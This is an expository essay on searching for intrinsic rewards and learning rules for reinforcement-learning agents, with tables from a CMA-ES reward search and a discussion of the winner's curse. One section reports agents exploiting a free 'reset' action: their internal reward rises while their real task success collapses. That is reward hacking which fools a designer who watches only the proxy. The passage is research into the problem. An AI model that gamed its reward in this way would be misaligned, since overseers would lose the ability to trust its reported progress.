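Suppose the agent is in B and steps left or right with equal probability. A single parameter θ controls the choice, so ∇log π is 0.5 for a step right. Let η be a bonus for stepping right. After one step right, ∂Gₜ/∂η is 1 and ∂θ′/∂η is 0.5α. If the external return in new attempts rises by 0.2 per unit of θ′, then ∂J/∂η is 0.1α, and the bonus should grow. If stepping right leads to a trap and the external return falls by 0.2 per unit, the bonus should shrink.

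If none of the new attempts earns any external reward, the estimate of ∂J/∂θ′ is 0 and the bonus doesn't change, so this gradient can't improve exploration before the agent first reaches the goal. It also measures the bonus's effect over only one update. It would miss the benefits of practice in the version of the box experiment with no early food, which came up to 10,000 steps later. An outer process that measures results over whole lifetimes can include such delayed effects. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues learned intrinsic rewards over many lifetimes and reported that these rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and after changes in how the environment behaved.

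An outer process can choose the learning rule as well as the reward. In 2020, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues discovered an update rule in toy environments that also worked on Atari games. In 2025 they reported another rule, discovered from a population of agents across many environments. Metoyer's paper reports that this rule surpassed existing rules on Atari and outperformed several algorithms on benchmarks that the discovery process hadn't used. This is good evidence that what an outer search finds can transfer to new tasks. But an agent using a discovered update rule still learns from the new task's own reward, whereas a searched reward has to reward the right things in that task.

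### Selecting among agents while they train

Population selection changes internal rewards during training, without computing a gradient through the learning rule. Branwen describes how Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used it in 2018 to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The external result was whether a team won the match, and learning from that alone would have been very slow.

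The agents therefore learned from internal rewards for events within the match, based on points for flags and attacks. These points are an imperfect guide, since an agent can collect many of them while its team loses. After each set of matches, the outer process replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and other training settings. This selection would tend to remove internal rewards that led agents to collect points but lose matches.

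Branwen argues that accurate copying is essential to this kind of improvement. Companies vary and compete, but a successful company can't reliably reproduce whatever made it successful, so the average company improves slowly. A program can copy a neural network exactly and then change only the numbers being tested.

Copying a trained agent could also cause shielding. The copy already plays well, so it may keep winning for a while even if its new internal rewards are harmful. Training a fresh agent with each set of rewards would test them more cleanly, but it would take much more computation.

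### A search over twelve numbers

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tests rewards on fresh agents. Metoyer gave agents in small grid worlds four needs, each relieved by one event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or changing the state of a door or box. Each need had a weight in the drive, an amount by which the event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back, so a candidate reward was a set of twelve numbers. A negative weight could turn an event into a penalty.

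Two search methods tried 120 candidates each. Random search drew all 120 in advance. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method, drew ten at a time from a normal distribution, then shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. The score was the average success rate over all of training, which Metoyer calls the area of the learning curve. An agent that failed for the first half of training and always succeeded afterwards would score 0.5.

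Metoyer trained agents with each candidate on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, using three seeds per task. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. Metoyer then re-evaluated the top three candidates from each method on ten new seeds per task and kept the best from each. Choosing twelve numbers this way took 1,560 training runs, or about 3.1 billion steps.

The final test used 20 more seeds per task and added a version of KeyCorridor that had played no part in the search. The table gives the average area, with the number of solved seeds in brackets:

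| Reward added to the external reward | KeyCorridor (new task) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

Before the search, Metoyer publicly registered three comparisons on the new task: the CMA-ES reward against the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and no added reward. The CMA-ES reward beat all three by a clear margin. However, it solved the task on 4 of 20 seeds, while the hand-designed drives from Metoyer's earlier study solved it on all 20. On KeyCorridor, the hand-designed "grasp" and "open" needs responded only to picking up the key and opening the locked door, so their designer had already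 identified which object to pick up and which door to open.

Metoyer suggests another reason for the gap. The CMA-ES reward was given only for the first pickup, the first drop and the first change to a door or box in each attempt. KeyCorridor has several doors, so the agent could use up the door reward on an unlocked one. The hand-designed need to open kept growing until the agent opened the locked door. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and the experiment can't separate it from the effect of choosing the events by hand. The CMA-ES reward did much better than the hand-designed drives on UnlockPickup, where those drives responded to any pickup or door change.

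The selected reward gave 0.24 for the first drop, more than for the first pickup (0.16) or the first door change (0.10). Dropping an object doesn't help in DoorKey, but in the other two tasks the agent can carry only one object and has to put down the key before picking up the target. The bonus for dropping may therefore have helped the reward transfer. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the randomly drawn candidates that rewarded dropping scored lower on average than those that penalised it.

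### Why the best search scores were too high

The CMA-ES finalists had the highest scores during the search, but their lead disappeared on new seeds:

| Finalist | Score during search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
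| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The fall in all three CMA-ES scores fits the *winner's curse*. A candidate can score high because it is good or because its seeds were lucky, and choosing the highest score favours both. Scoring it again on new seeds removes the advantage it got from luck. If 120 candidates were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The same effect makes the maximum of a critic's noisy estimates too high.

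The winner's curse can't be the whole explanation, because the random-search finalists were also the best of 120 and their scores rose. The two groups of finalists were tested on different new seeds, so one group may have had an easier test. Seeds could also have distorted the search, because each batch of ten candidates shared the same seeds. Two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from the same batch, so an easy set of seeds could have raised both scores. Metoyer mentions different seeds as a possible cause but didn't test this.

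Metoyer used the second round of scores to pick one finalist from each group, so the 20 seeds of the final test give a fairer comparison. In that test, the CMA-ES reward averaged 0.59 across the two training tasks, and the random-search reward averaged 0.58.

Random search may have kept up because the problem was easier than one would expect of a search over twelve numbers. Metoyer proposes that four choices mattered most: giving pickups and door changes positive weights, and not letting either need grow back. A random candidate has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right, so seven or eight of 120 candidates should do so.

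### An exploit that was absent from the search

None of the search environments let agents reset their needs. Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and gave half of them a free reset action. The average area was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 for agents with no added reward. But the average internal reward per attempt was slightly higher with the reset, at 0.637 versus 0.592. A designer who monitored only the internal reward would have thought the agents with the reset were doing better.

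Metoyer had predicted this collapse from the reward's weights. Each need starts at 0.5, so a reset on the first step earns a quarter of the sum of the four weights. The CMA-ES reward's weights add to about 2.56, so the reset earns 0.64, the most any attempt can earn from these drives. The search did not penalise a high sum, because its agents could collect the relief only by causing the events.

If the search environments had included the reset, rewards with this weakness would probably have scored badly. The search might then have favoured weights that add up to zero or less, so that a reset on the first step earned no reward. Whether such a reward would still help agents learn is an open question. Metoyer recommends that the search environments include every exploit the designer can anticipate, along with tasks that differ more in structure.

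### When a slow outer test can correct a fast inner reward

Branwen argues that, in general, an outer test based on real results will eventually correct an inner process that has gone wrong. For example, a company can plan by any method and pursue any internal target, such as daily users, but it must make a profit in the end. Branwen concludes that better inner methods can reduce the need for the outer test, but removing it is unwise while the inner objective differs from the real one.

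But correction may come too late. Branwen notes that a large failing company can take decades to go out of business. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments with language models trained on majority votes, a few known answers could be used to tell when to stop training, before the model collapsed. If developers checked every 50 steps and saved a copy of the model each time, they could go back to a good version, but a check at the end of training would only tell them that the model had collapsed. Selection also can't help an agent that a mistake has killed, though it may help later generations.

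Testing more often makes each comparison less reliable if each test uses less data. Suppose agents trained with one internal reward succeed 55 percent of the time and agents trained with another succeed 50 percent of the time. If the outer process compares them on ten attempts each and settles ties by coin toss, it will choose the worse reward about 41 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts each, the figure falls to about 1 percent. Branwen describes the outer test as slow but unbiased. A single measurement can be unbiased, but Metoyer's search shows that the highest of many measurements can still be misleading.

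More data doesn't help if the test never includes the situation in which the inner signal fails. KataGo trained on the true result of every game it played against itself, but those games rarely contained the ring positions that its critic evaluated incorrectly. Similarly, animals that seek saccharin evolved their taste for sweetness when sweet food usually contained calories. Selection could not adapt them to saccharin because it did not yet exist.

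Metoyer's reset experiment doesn't refute Branwen, because the outer search had already stopped when the reset appeared. The reward was frozen, so poor external results could no longer change it. If the search had continued in the new environment, it might have replaced the reward. An outer test can correct a failure that it measures if the damage is reversible and some available reward does better, but it doesn't rule out exploits that first appear after testing ends.
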